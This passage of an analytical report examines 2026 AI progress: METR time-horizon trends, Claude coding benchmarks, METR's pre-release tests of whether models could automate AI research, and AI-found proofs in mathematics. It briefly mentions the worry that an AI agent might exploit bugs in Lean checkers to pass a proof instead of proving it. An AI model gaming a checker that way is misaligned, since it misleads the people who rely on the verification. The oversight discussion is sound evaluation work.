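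For the strongest models, the new curve and METR's formula give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours, the result tracked METR's chart almost perfectly. But they found no reason to expect the curve to stay straight beyond 30 hours, where the older tasks end. If the curve flattens again, a small improvement in AI could increase the length of tasks it can complete from two weeks to several months. The curve could also get steeper, in which case months of progress would increase that length very little.

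A more damaging objection comes from the work that AI companies give their models. Using internal data that OpenAI and Google had published, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated 80% horizons for real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times higher for OpenAI's models and 41 times higher for Google's. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on those in METR's original set.

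If these figures are right, Greenblatt's halving still greatly overstates the length of tasks AI can complete, at least when a company wants it to succeed 80% of the time. The gap is also growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the chart suggests. A fixed discount would therefore become more misleading every month.

But Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR hadn't measured the models, so Naam used time horizons estimated from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Real assignments can also be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If more than a fifth are, no agent can reach 80% on tasks of any length. METR mostly avoids this problem because people have completed most of its tasks. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other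 two companies, which is hard to check because Anthropic has published less detailed data. It is still difficult to explain away the whole factor of 33.

### Will the trend bend upward?

All the extrapolations above assume that each doubling takes the same time. If each one takes less time than the last, growth is superexponential, and the line on METR's chart curves upward.

The main argument for expecting this is that AI now speeds up the research used to build its successors, which would make each doubling come sooner than the last. METR reported in early November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans.

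Someone who can run a two-month software project can usually run a four-month one, because both require much the same planning, record-keeping and correction of mistakes. Once AI has those skills, its horizon might lengthen very quickly, which would correspond to another flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's curve.

The doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has been falling. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is 110 days.

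METR has so far modelled the trend as an exponential. In its 2025 paper, it compared this with a hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better. Those data end before most of the recent acceleration, so the comparison is little evidence about 2026. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed to a more direct test. The superexponential curve in *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, but GPT-5, released that August, had managed 25 minutes. A few months into 2026, the best model's 80% horizon was still little more than an hour.

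Doubling times can also shorten because of a single increase in the growth rate. From about 2024, AI companies put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. This works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. It found no clear acceleration on a fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. Growth could therefore have moved from one steady rate to a faster one, and might slow again when companies can't expand this training so quickly.

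METR's chart can't settle the matter because it covers only public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) conceded that the public models alone fit steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, but he thinks that explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Unreleased models also count towards Anthropic's forecast, but a lead of about four months adds only one more doubling of task length.

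Gradually shrinking doubling times would also make little difference by early 2027. If the first doubling after February 2026 takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, task length reaches only about 120 hours in March 2027, compared with 94 if the doubling time stays constant, even though the curve goes to infinity in September 2029. If each doubling takes 15% less time, the March 2027 figure is about 150 hours, and the curve goes to infinity in the summer of 2028. The fall in doubling time from 135 days to 110, over roughly four doublings, suggests a reduction nearer 5% per doubling, though it compares different sets of tasks. To reach 2,000 hours on METR's tasks by March 2027, which would already be six months behind schedule, each doubling would have to take almost a third less time than the last.

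A sudden change of pace would matter more. If AI in general began to improve twice as fast in November 2026, the doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 65. A horizon of 40 hours in late November would then grow to about 430 hours by the start of July 2027. That is nearly eleven working weeks on METR's tasks, or a little over five inside a company after applying Greenblatt's discount.

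## How much has each Claude release improved at coding?

METR's older chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic has since released several stronger models and published coding scores with each one. These scores are easier to misread than time horizons because the benchmarks changed between releases and the models differ a lot in price.

Anthropic sells Claude in several grades. Sonnet is mid-priced and Opus costs more. Mythos costs more still, and only selected organisations can use it, because its skill at breaking into software makes it dangerous. Fable is the same model as Mythos with stronger safeguards, so Anthropic sells it to everyone. In 2025 and 2026, the company released a model stronger than all its earlier ones about every two months.

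### Which benchmarks still separate the models?

| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench (version) | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62.3% | – | – | – | – |
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 72.5% | – | – | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2% | – | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | 45.9% | 59.3% (2.0) | – | – |
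| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 65.4% (2.0) | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 93.9% | 77.8% | – | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 88.0% (2.1) | – | – |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | – | – | – | 32.4% | 56.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | – | – | – | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | – | – | – | 49.1% | 69.9% |

VentureBeat and HackerNoon reported the scores for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and R&D World (2026) compiled those for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from Anthropic's documents. The last three rows come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. CodingFleet, a blog, lists scores on SWE-bench Pro without naming most of the models, so the figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are inferred from the order of the scores.

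SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people have checked for fairness, is now saturated. Mythos 5 fails only about 22 of them, and some of those may be faulty. SWE-bench Pro is harder. Its problems come from software still in active development and need larger code changes, according to Agentpedia. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Pro leaves some room for improvement, but Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.2 no longer includes either benchmark.

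Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete by typing commands, as a system administrator would. Version 2.1 is also close to saturation, and safeguards can lower a model's score on it. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, almost four points below Mythos 5, although they are the same model. Digital Applied (2026) explains that a safeguard switched Fable to the weaker Opus 4.8 midway through 20.9% of its attempts. On the newer version 3.0, the best model last summer was Opus 5, which scored only 43.5% according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

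FrontierCode, a test from the coding-agent company Cognition, requires a model to solve difficult tasks with code that meets the standards of a well-maintained commercial product. FrontierSWE also tests agents on software engineering. The best Claude model still fails half the tasks on FrontierCode and almost a third on FrontierSWE, so for now both can measure further progress.

### One large jump among ordinary steps

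Percentages make progress at high scores look small. Going from 90% to 95% eliminates half of a model's failures, while going from 50% to 55% eliminates only a tenth. The number of problems a model solves for each one it fails is a fairer measure. On SWE-bench Verified, this number rose fairly evenly from 1.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.2 for Opus 4.5 nine months later. Opus 4.6 stayed at 4.2, but the benchmark's ceiling was higher than the 81% that both models scored. Two months after Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview solved 15 problems for each failure, and Mythos 5 later solved 21.

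Results are similar on SWE-bench Pro, where scores are further from 100%. Opus 4.5 solved 0.8 problems for each one it failed, Opus 4.6 solved 1.1, Mythos Preview solved 3.5, and Mythos 5 solved 4.1.

The bug reports and their solutions are public, so a model might have seen the answers during training. Anthropic checked for this with Mythos Preview by discarding problems the model could have memorized, using looser and stricter definitions of "memorized". The improvement remained under every definition, according to *Section 6*, a page of notes on the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety and abilities.

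Some of the April jump, which looked like two months of progress, also came from Anthropic offering a much more expensive product. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Mythos 5, which costs twice as much as Opus. Anthropic charged the same for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so the Opus models better show what a fixed amount of money could buy. If CodingFleet's list is in order of release, their scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 45.9% to 53.4%, 64.3% and 69.2% by June 2026, with no sudden leap. Over the summer, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on the CursorBench benchmark at half the cost per task, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*.

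The size of an improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. CodingFleet calls the 11-point rise from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 the largest in the history of SWE-bench Pro, but that is true only if one ignores Mythos Preview, which had already reached 77.8% though it was not on general sale. Anthropic told customers that they would find Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. The main advance in June was that far more people could use a model of this strength, for less than half the price.

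The autumn gains call for the same caution. In the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the number of tasks solved per failure doubled on FrontierCode and rose 1.8-fold on FrontierSWE. But starting from Fable 5.1 makes the improvement look larger, because that model had the lowest score of the five in Anthropic's table on both benchmarks, behind rivals from OpenAI and Google. Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, had already gained 13 of the 17 points on FrontierCode and 6 of the 14 on FrontierSWE. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, called the new model "moderately more capable" than the old one, which fits Fable 5.2's smaller lead over Opus 5.5 better than its larger lead over Fable 5.1.

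How much Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 is hard to say because the benchmarks in the table change at that point. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic told customers Fable 5.1 was better at coding than Fable 5. In the system card, Anthropic judged the model's likely effect on the company's own research to be in line with current trends.

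None of these scores measures how much more useful a model is to the person working with it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured this directly, by randomly assigning participants either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and giving them eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8x speed-up from four months of new models. However, a program's running time is very easy to measure, and a single task is weak evidence about the rest of an engineer's work.

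The coding gains from each Claude release were larger on average in 2026, but they did not keep growing. On SWE-bench Verified, the number of problems solved per failure rose 2.6-fold in the nine months to November 2025, then fivefold in the next six and a half months. Almost all of that acceleration came from Mythos Preview. Greenblatt's schedule for powerful AI by March 2027 required each few months of 2026 to bring more progress than the last. The June release brought much less progress than the April one, and the autumn releases look like a return to a good, ordinary pace.

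### METR's tests before release

METR tests new Claude models before Anthropic releases them, mainly to find out whether they could take over AI research. In April, METR gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem whose solution nobody had published. The model found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two, according to the *METR* page of the notes on the system card. An experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with these ideas, test them and implement them. But the model was poor at telling good ideas from bad ones, did too little to test its hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions.

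In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them focused on research. It generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's tests. But it still sometimes misunderstood nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information.

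METR called the advance "roughly on-trend" and thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". It was less confident in this than it wanted to be because the 38 tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR said it would need harder tasks, more time and more information from Anthropic. The limited information Anthropic shared also suggested that the advance was on trend.

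For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI's effect on the company's research. METR added a few tests of its own over ten working days. In a task called Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. In the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a public competition, it trains a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible with limited resources. A third test uses a collection of conceptual arguments that people have rated. Anthropic described METR's findings as "consistent" with its own view that the model's effect on its research was on trend, though this description deserves a bit less weight than a verdict in METR's own words.

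By late September, METR was asking whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Its evaluation again used the NanoGPT task and the conceptual arguments, as part of a set of five.

METR had formed its view of Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. It found the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on a strong performance on the NanoGPT Speedrun and reports from Anthropic's staff. Fable 5.1 had been on sale for only three weeks by then, so the release dates in the table make the gap between the two models look longer than it was. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D, but thought it unlikely.

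METR's answer was no in both June and September, but the evidence behind it changed. In June it came mostly from METR's own tests, which had become partly too easy for the model. By the autumn, METR relied much more on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summaries before METR signed off on them. METR was not paid for this work. An outsider can be reasonably confident that these models could not run a laboratory's research alone, because METR reached the same conclusion both times and the models' failures of judgement were easy to see. There is much less evidence about how far short they fell.

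### Huge projects that are easy to check

AI's best coding results go far beyond anything in these tests. Stripe, a payments company, told Anthropic that Fable 5 had converted a 50-million-line program in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. In early 2026, Greenblatt found that AI's 50% time horizon on projects of this sort was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be 4 times as long, and he thought well over 100 times was plausible.

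In the Redwood Research post where he moved his dates earlier, his estimate covers only projects whose results are easy and cheap to check and that don't depend on ideas nobody has put on the internet. He thought the 50% horizon of public models on such projects was between a month and several years on 1 March, if the AI could spend about as much as the human work would have cost. He expected it to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026.

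These projects suit AI because it can write a large set of tests to measure its own success. It runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails and repeats this until the budget runs out. A bad decision early on does little harm, since a later test will usually expose it. Several copies of the AI can write tests separately, so one copy's mistake doesn't ruin the project. In principle, an AI that can always notice and fix its errors could complete a task of any length. Greenblatt therefore thinks the time horizon on these projects is already growing superexponentially.

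AI companies can also train models on such tasks more easily, because a program can grade the results. Greenblatt thinks this is the smaller advantage. AI does far better when it can check its own work than when only the company training it can do so. SWE-bench falls in the second group, because the model never sees the tests that decide its score. This may be why SWE-bench, which consists of small bug fixes, took until 2026 to saturate while AI was already building very large programs.

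The products were impressive but rough. One of Greenblatt's two projects seemed to match or beat a large commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The other was mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code quality was low in both. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing general guidance beforehand. During the work, he had to remind the AI what mattered most, tell it to keep going when it tried to stop, and ask it to clean up after itself. AI did especially well at reproducing existing software, where the original shows exactly what the copy should do. Stripe's conversion has the same advantage.

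A lot of professional coding involves work that no test can fully judge, such as figuring out what a customer wants or changing a program in a way that colleagues can still understand in five years. FrontierCode comes closer to measuring this work because it grades quality as well as correctness, and the best Claude model passes only half of its tasks. Reliability is also a limit. Greenblatt guessed that even on easily checked projects, the 90% horizon at the end of 2026 would be hours or days. A company could give AI a year-long project with a fair chance of success, but couldn't count on the project being completed.

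The advantage also shrank quickly when he gave AI tasks closer to research. When the task was to improve an already well-optimized piece of AI R&D, it made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It had few good ideas, chose badly among them and spent much of its time on small adjustments or waiting for experiments to finish. On straightforward safety research, his system could do work that would take a person from a day to a few weeks, often by making up for poor judgement with thoroughness. He thought AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its general ability to act as an agent.

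Some work at AI companies fits his two conditions, such as building internal tools or writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact description. But most of their research needs either judgement or expensive experiments. For example, a change to a training run can look fine in a small test and fail at full scale, and full-scale runs are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Greenblatt thought AI might need to use expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts do to automate such work completely, and in spring 2026 he put that at least several years away. He also thought a large speed-up might not require this, because much progress comes from fairly uninspired research, and very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could do more of it.

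## Does AI match Nobel laureates in mathematics and science?

Amodei's definition requires powerful AI to outdo Nobel laureates in fields including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. In programming, AI can build enormous software but often lacks judgement. The strongest evidence that AI meets this standard is in mathematics, where it settled several famous open problems between May and November 2026. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but these problems allow almost as good a comparison because the best mathematicians alive had tried and failed to solve them.

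| 2026 | Result | AI system | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Internal OpenAI model | Mathematicians read the proof |
| By July | Jacobian conjecture disproved | Claude Fable | Direct calculation |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem solved | OpenAI's AI | Lean |
| October | 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses refuted | Internal Anthropic model | Two specialists reworked the proof |
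| November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Internal Claude model | Lean |
| November | Four papers on lattice cryptography | Internal Claude model | Lean, then a panel of cryptographers |

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a cleverly scaled grid does slightly better, with

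n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays the same however many points there are. OpenAI (2026) reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

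The proof treats each point as a complex number, a + bi. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1, as (3 + 4i)/5 does, so a set in which many such differences recur has many unit distances. Erdős's grid is built from complex numbers with whole-number parts, which supply relatively few. The model switched to larger number systems, where the supply grows exponentially with the size of the system, f. Suppose there are n = A^f points and each has about B^f others at distance 1, with B greater than 1. The number of pairs is then roughly

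A^f × B^f = n^(1 + log B / log A)

and the exponent stays above 1 as f grows.

People did little before the proof existed. OpenAI's staff gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős's problems, and it disproved one of them, the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then used OpenAI's coding agent to improve the explanation. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, says that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result. Alon and his eight co-authors also checked the argument and wrote a shorter version. They found the original "unnecessarily subtle" in places, and Sawin saw that a single prime number was enough for a step where the model had used many.

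The proof used tools that number theorists had known for decades. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been much richer, because it would probably have needed new ideas. Still, no one had used the known tools to settle the question, partly because most experts believed the conjecture. The model's notes include the idea that the enormous complexity of such number systems might be a source of counterexamples.

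The ability also soon spread beyond one company's secret model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea.

### Counterexamples, algorithms and fluids

The Jacobian conjecture is about functions made of polynomials that move every point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches the space around each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial function can undo the first. The counterexample found with Fable shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that the function sends two different points to the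 same place. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

In October, AI disproved two hypotheses about how fast computers can solve basic problems. The obvious methods take about n² steps to check whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no method could lower the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis made the same claim about n³ steps for finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified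 and strengthened. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent alone would save only about 1% of the steps, but the result matters because computer scientists had used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems have no faster solution.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September that its AI had found a blow-up. Computational Complexity (2026) recounts that, hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted results on closely related equations, obtained with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Their work built on a programme by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) said Buckmaster and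 Alpöge's arguments contained significant AI input, which they had spent weeks reworking into an acceptable form. In November the pair announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no outside force pushes the fluid.

According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof in OpenAI's solution does not correspond to the written proof. Lean checks only the Lean proof, so a reader of the written proof still has to check it by hand.

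Lean confirmed the proofs in Anthropic's four lattice papers, but it can't determine whether the attack they describe threatens encryption in use, so people had to judge that. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and new encryption methods rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in one. The attack is a quantum algorithm, found by the internal Claude model, that solves certain problems on specially structured lattices much faster than expected. Three of the papers instead support the security of some lattice systems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the American standards, though the group expects it to improve.

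### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers, and a simple formula estimates how many there are up to any limit. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that this estimate is always very accurate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Formally, the hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero.

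*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* (Howlett) reports that in August Claude could not prove it but made significant progress on a related problem. Alpöge then used an unreleased Claude model to find a proof of an even more general statement, which he published on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and a written version would run to about 250,000 pages. Few people had expected this so soon. Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

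The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof within a day. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical results. Two programs then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was Mathlib's statement, not an easier one with the same name, and several independent checkers accepted every step.

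Using several checkers matters more now that AI writes such long proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI had helped people find a series of bugs in Lean and similar software that year, and that some feared an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an agent do so unless someone asked it to. As a precaution, he had just built a checker that is mathematically proven never to accept an invalid proof, and the volunteers used it.

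Alpöge's contribution is harder to measure than the proof's correctness. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. He says that he had them try to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and that he found the right place to apply those ideas. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he credits it with dozens of astonishing steps. His timeline of the advances runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a relevant result, to 16 November. The year's most famous proof therefore depended on a leading expert's guidance and a rival company's result, as well as an AI that was better than the expert at most of the remaining work.

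### What the benchmarks measured

Benchmarks had shown the same rise in ability, though they had too few difficult questions left even before the Riemann proof. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of original problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

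*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) covers many more subjects, including biology, chemistry, physics and the humanities, but its questions are much shorter. Experts wrote all 2,500 to be too hard for the AI models of the time. The best score in the original paper was 8%, and Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2. That model had tools and the early models did not, so some of the improvement comes from being able to look things up and run calculations.

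The exam is also least reliable in the fields with the least evidence of AI's ability. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology. Even a perfect score would only show that a model can answer questions whose answers were already known.

### Is solving famous problems enough?

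Winning a Nobel Prize usually takes more than answering a question someone else asked. Katalin Karikó worked on messenger RNA for decades, often without funding, before it became the basis of Covid vaccines and she shared the 2023 prize in medicine. Most of her peers considered the subject unpromising. She had to choose it, persist through years of failure, and decide which failures were worth learning from.

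People, not AI, chose the problems behind 2026's best-known results. Erdős posed the unit distance problem and Riemann posed his own, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic decided that AI should work on them. OpenAI wrote in May that AI can search, suggest and verify, while people "choose the problems that matter". A company can also try AI on hundreds of problems and announce only the ones it solves. The proofs are just as correct either way, but they are little evidence of how often AI would solve a problem that a researcher happened to need solved.

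Choosing a problem well depends on taste, the sense of which questions will lead to results. Models did badly when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and Epoch AI found that they tended to reuse existing ideas on its own research tasks. But neither organisation tested taste in mathematics, where AI might do better.

Another objection is that AI's proofs may not advance mathematics much. Mathematicians value a problem like the Riemann hypothesis largely for the new mathematics that solving it should require. Five days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution might spoil that problem as a source of further advances. In November, he ordered three new results from best to least understood in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), starting with a readable proof about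 a simpler fluid equation and ending with the Riemann proof, which has millions of lines of code. Researchers may need years to extract the ideas from the Riemann proof. Thomas Bloom, one of Alon's co-authors, gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the unit distance proof had taught mathematicians anything new.

These objections are weaker than they first appear, because many great mathematicians and some Nobel laureates are famous for solving problems posed by others. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that solved the problem of predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had posed the problem about fifty years earlier and had long run a contest to score attempts at it.

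AI also doesn't always need an expert like Alpöge. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. Williams counts 706, while Torres, summarizing Quanta Magazine, gives 377 and adds that most came from a single prompt. On 12 November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that many had not yet been through all the tests that the Riemann proof later passed, but even a fraction of them would be far more than a person could produce in a career.

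Amodei's example of laureate-level mathematics is proving unsolved theorems, and a person who had proved the ones AI has proved would have won every prize in the field. By that standard, AI is now at laureate level in mathematics and much of theoretical computer science. It has not shown that it could direct a mathematics department, which is closer to what Greenblatt's test of taking over remote research would require.

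### Why mathematics came first

Mathematics has the same two advantages as huge software projects: a program can mark the answers during training, and AI can check its own work. Suppose an attempt at a proof has only one chance in a thousand of succeeding. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

and Lean can pick it out from the failures. Without such a checker, the correct attempt would be hidden among thousands of plausible wrong ones, and someone with excellent judgement would have to find it.

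In biology, each attempt might take weeks and use up expensive materials. The result can be ambiguous, as when a drug works in one kind of cell but not another. An AI that succeeded one time in a thousand would be very useful to a mathematician but almost useless to a laboratory that can run only twenty experiments a year.

The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams suggests this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, because nobody can test a wedding plan many times.

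### Biology, chemistry and physics

AI's hypotheses in biology have passed some laboratory tests, though far less dramatic ones. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues at Google, describes a group of AI agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. The researchers asked the agents for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose which suggestions to test, and some of the drugs slowed the growth of cancer cells in a dish at doses that patients could take.

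The same system worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation through years of experiments but hadn't yet published it. This is impressive, but New Scientist reported that the team had published part of the answer in 2023 and that the AI had access to that paper. The team had also done a large part of the work by identifying a question worth asking, which it then gave to the AI.

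Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues at FutureHouse had AI do more of the research cycle in *Robin* (2025). Their system read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested an experiment and drugs to try. People did the laboratory work. The system then analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment and identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a promising treatment. This was also a test on cells, and most drugs that look promising in cells never help patients.

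These systems used models much weaker than today's. AI could now make better proposals, but testing them would still require the same experiments. A treatment that AI proposed in the autumn of 2026 could not complete clinical trials by July 2027, however good it was. Amodei's definition allows for such delays, but because of them, proof that AI can do laureate-level biology would probably come well after it gained the ability. So far, there is good evidence that AI can suggest useful experiments in biology and chemistry, but little that it does so better than the best scientists.

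Physics falls between mathematics and biology on this question. The Navier–Stokes solution shows that AI can now do very advanced mathematics that physicists care about. But Tao pointed out that solving the problem would not transform how anyone models the weather or climate, because engineers and forecasters already know from experience where their fluid simulations work. Discovering a new fact about nature still requires deciding what to observe and observing it with an instrument.

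### Engineering and writing

In engineering, AI also does best where a computer can score the design. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs, measures how well they perform and improves the best ones. It found a better way to assign work to Google's computers, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and it simplified part of a chip design. Engineers first had to choose the target and write the scoring program. Bridges, engines and factories involve constraints that are much harder to put into a scoring program, such as what a supplier can deliver or what a crew will do wrong. Outside software, AI's engineering is useful but doesn't yet look like the work of the world's best engineers.

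No program scores writing, so researchers have to ask readers to judge it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how well AI models and writers with graduate training imitated 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing for both its quality and its likeness to the author.

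However, the passages were at most 450 words long, and a typical novel is nearly 200 times that length. A novelist also has to invent characters, sustain a plot and develop an original voice, whereas the models were imitating prize-winning authors. Writing a good page in someone else's style falls far short of writing the "extremely good" novel in Amodei's definition.

Amodei named five fields, so AI would have to match Nobel laureates in at least three to match them in "most". It does so in mathematics and is close in programming, where weak judgement still holds it back. The third field would have to be biology, engineering or writing, and in each of these someone has to judge the work without a program to check it.

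## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

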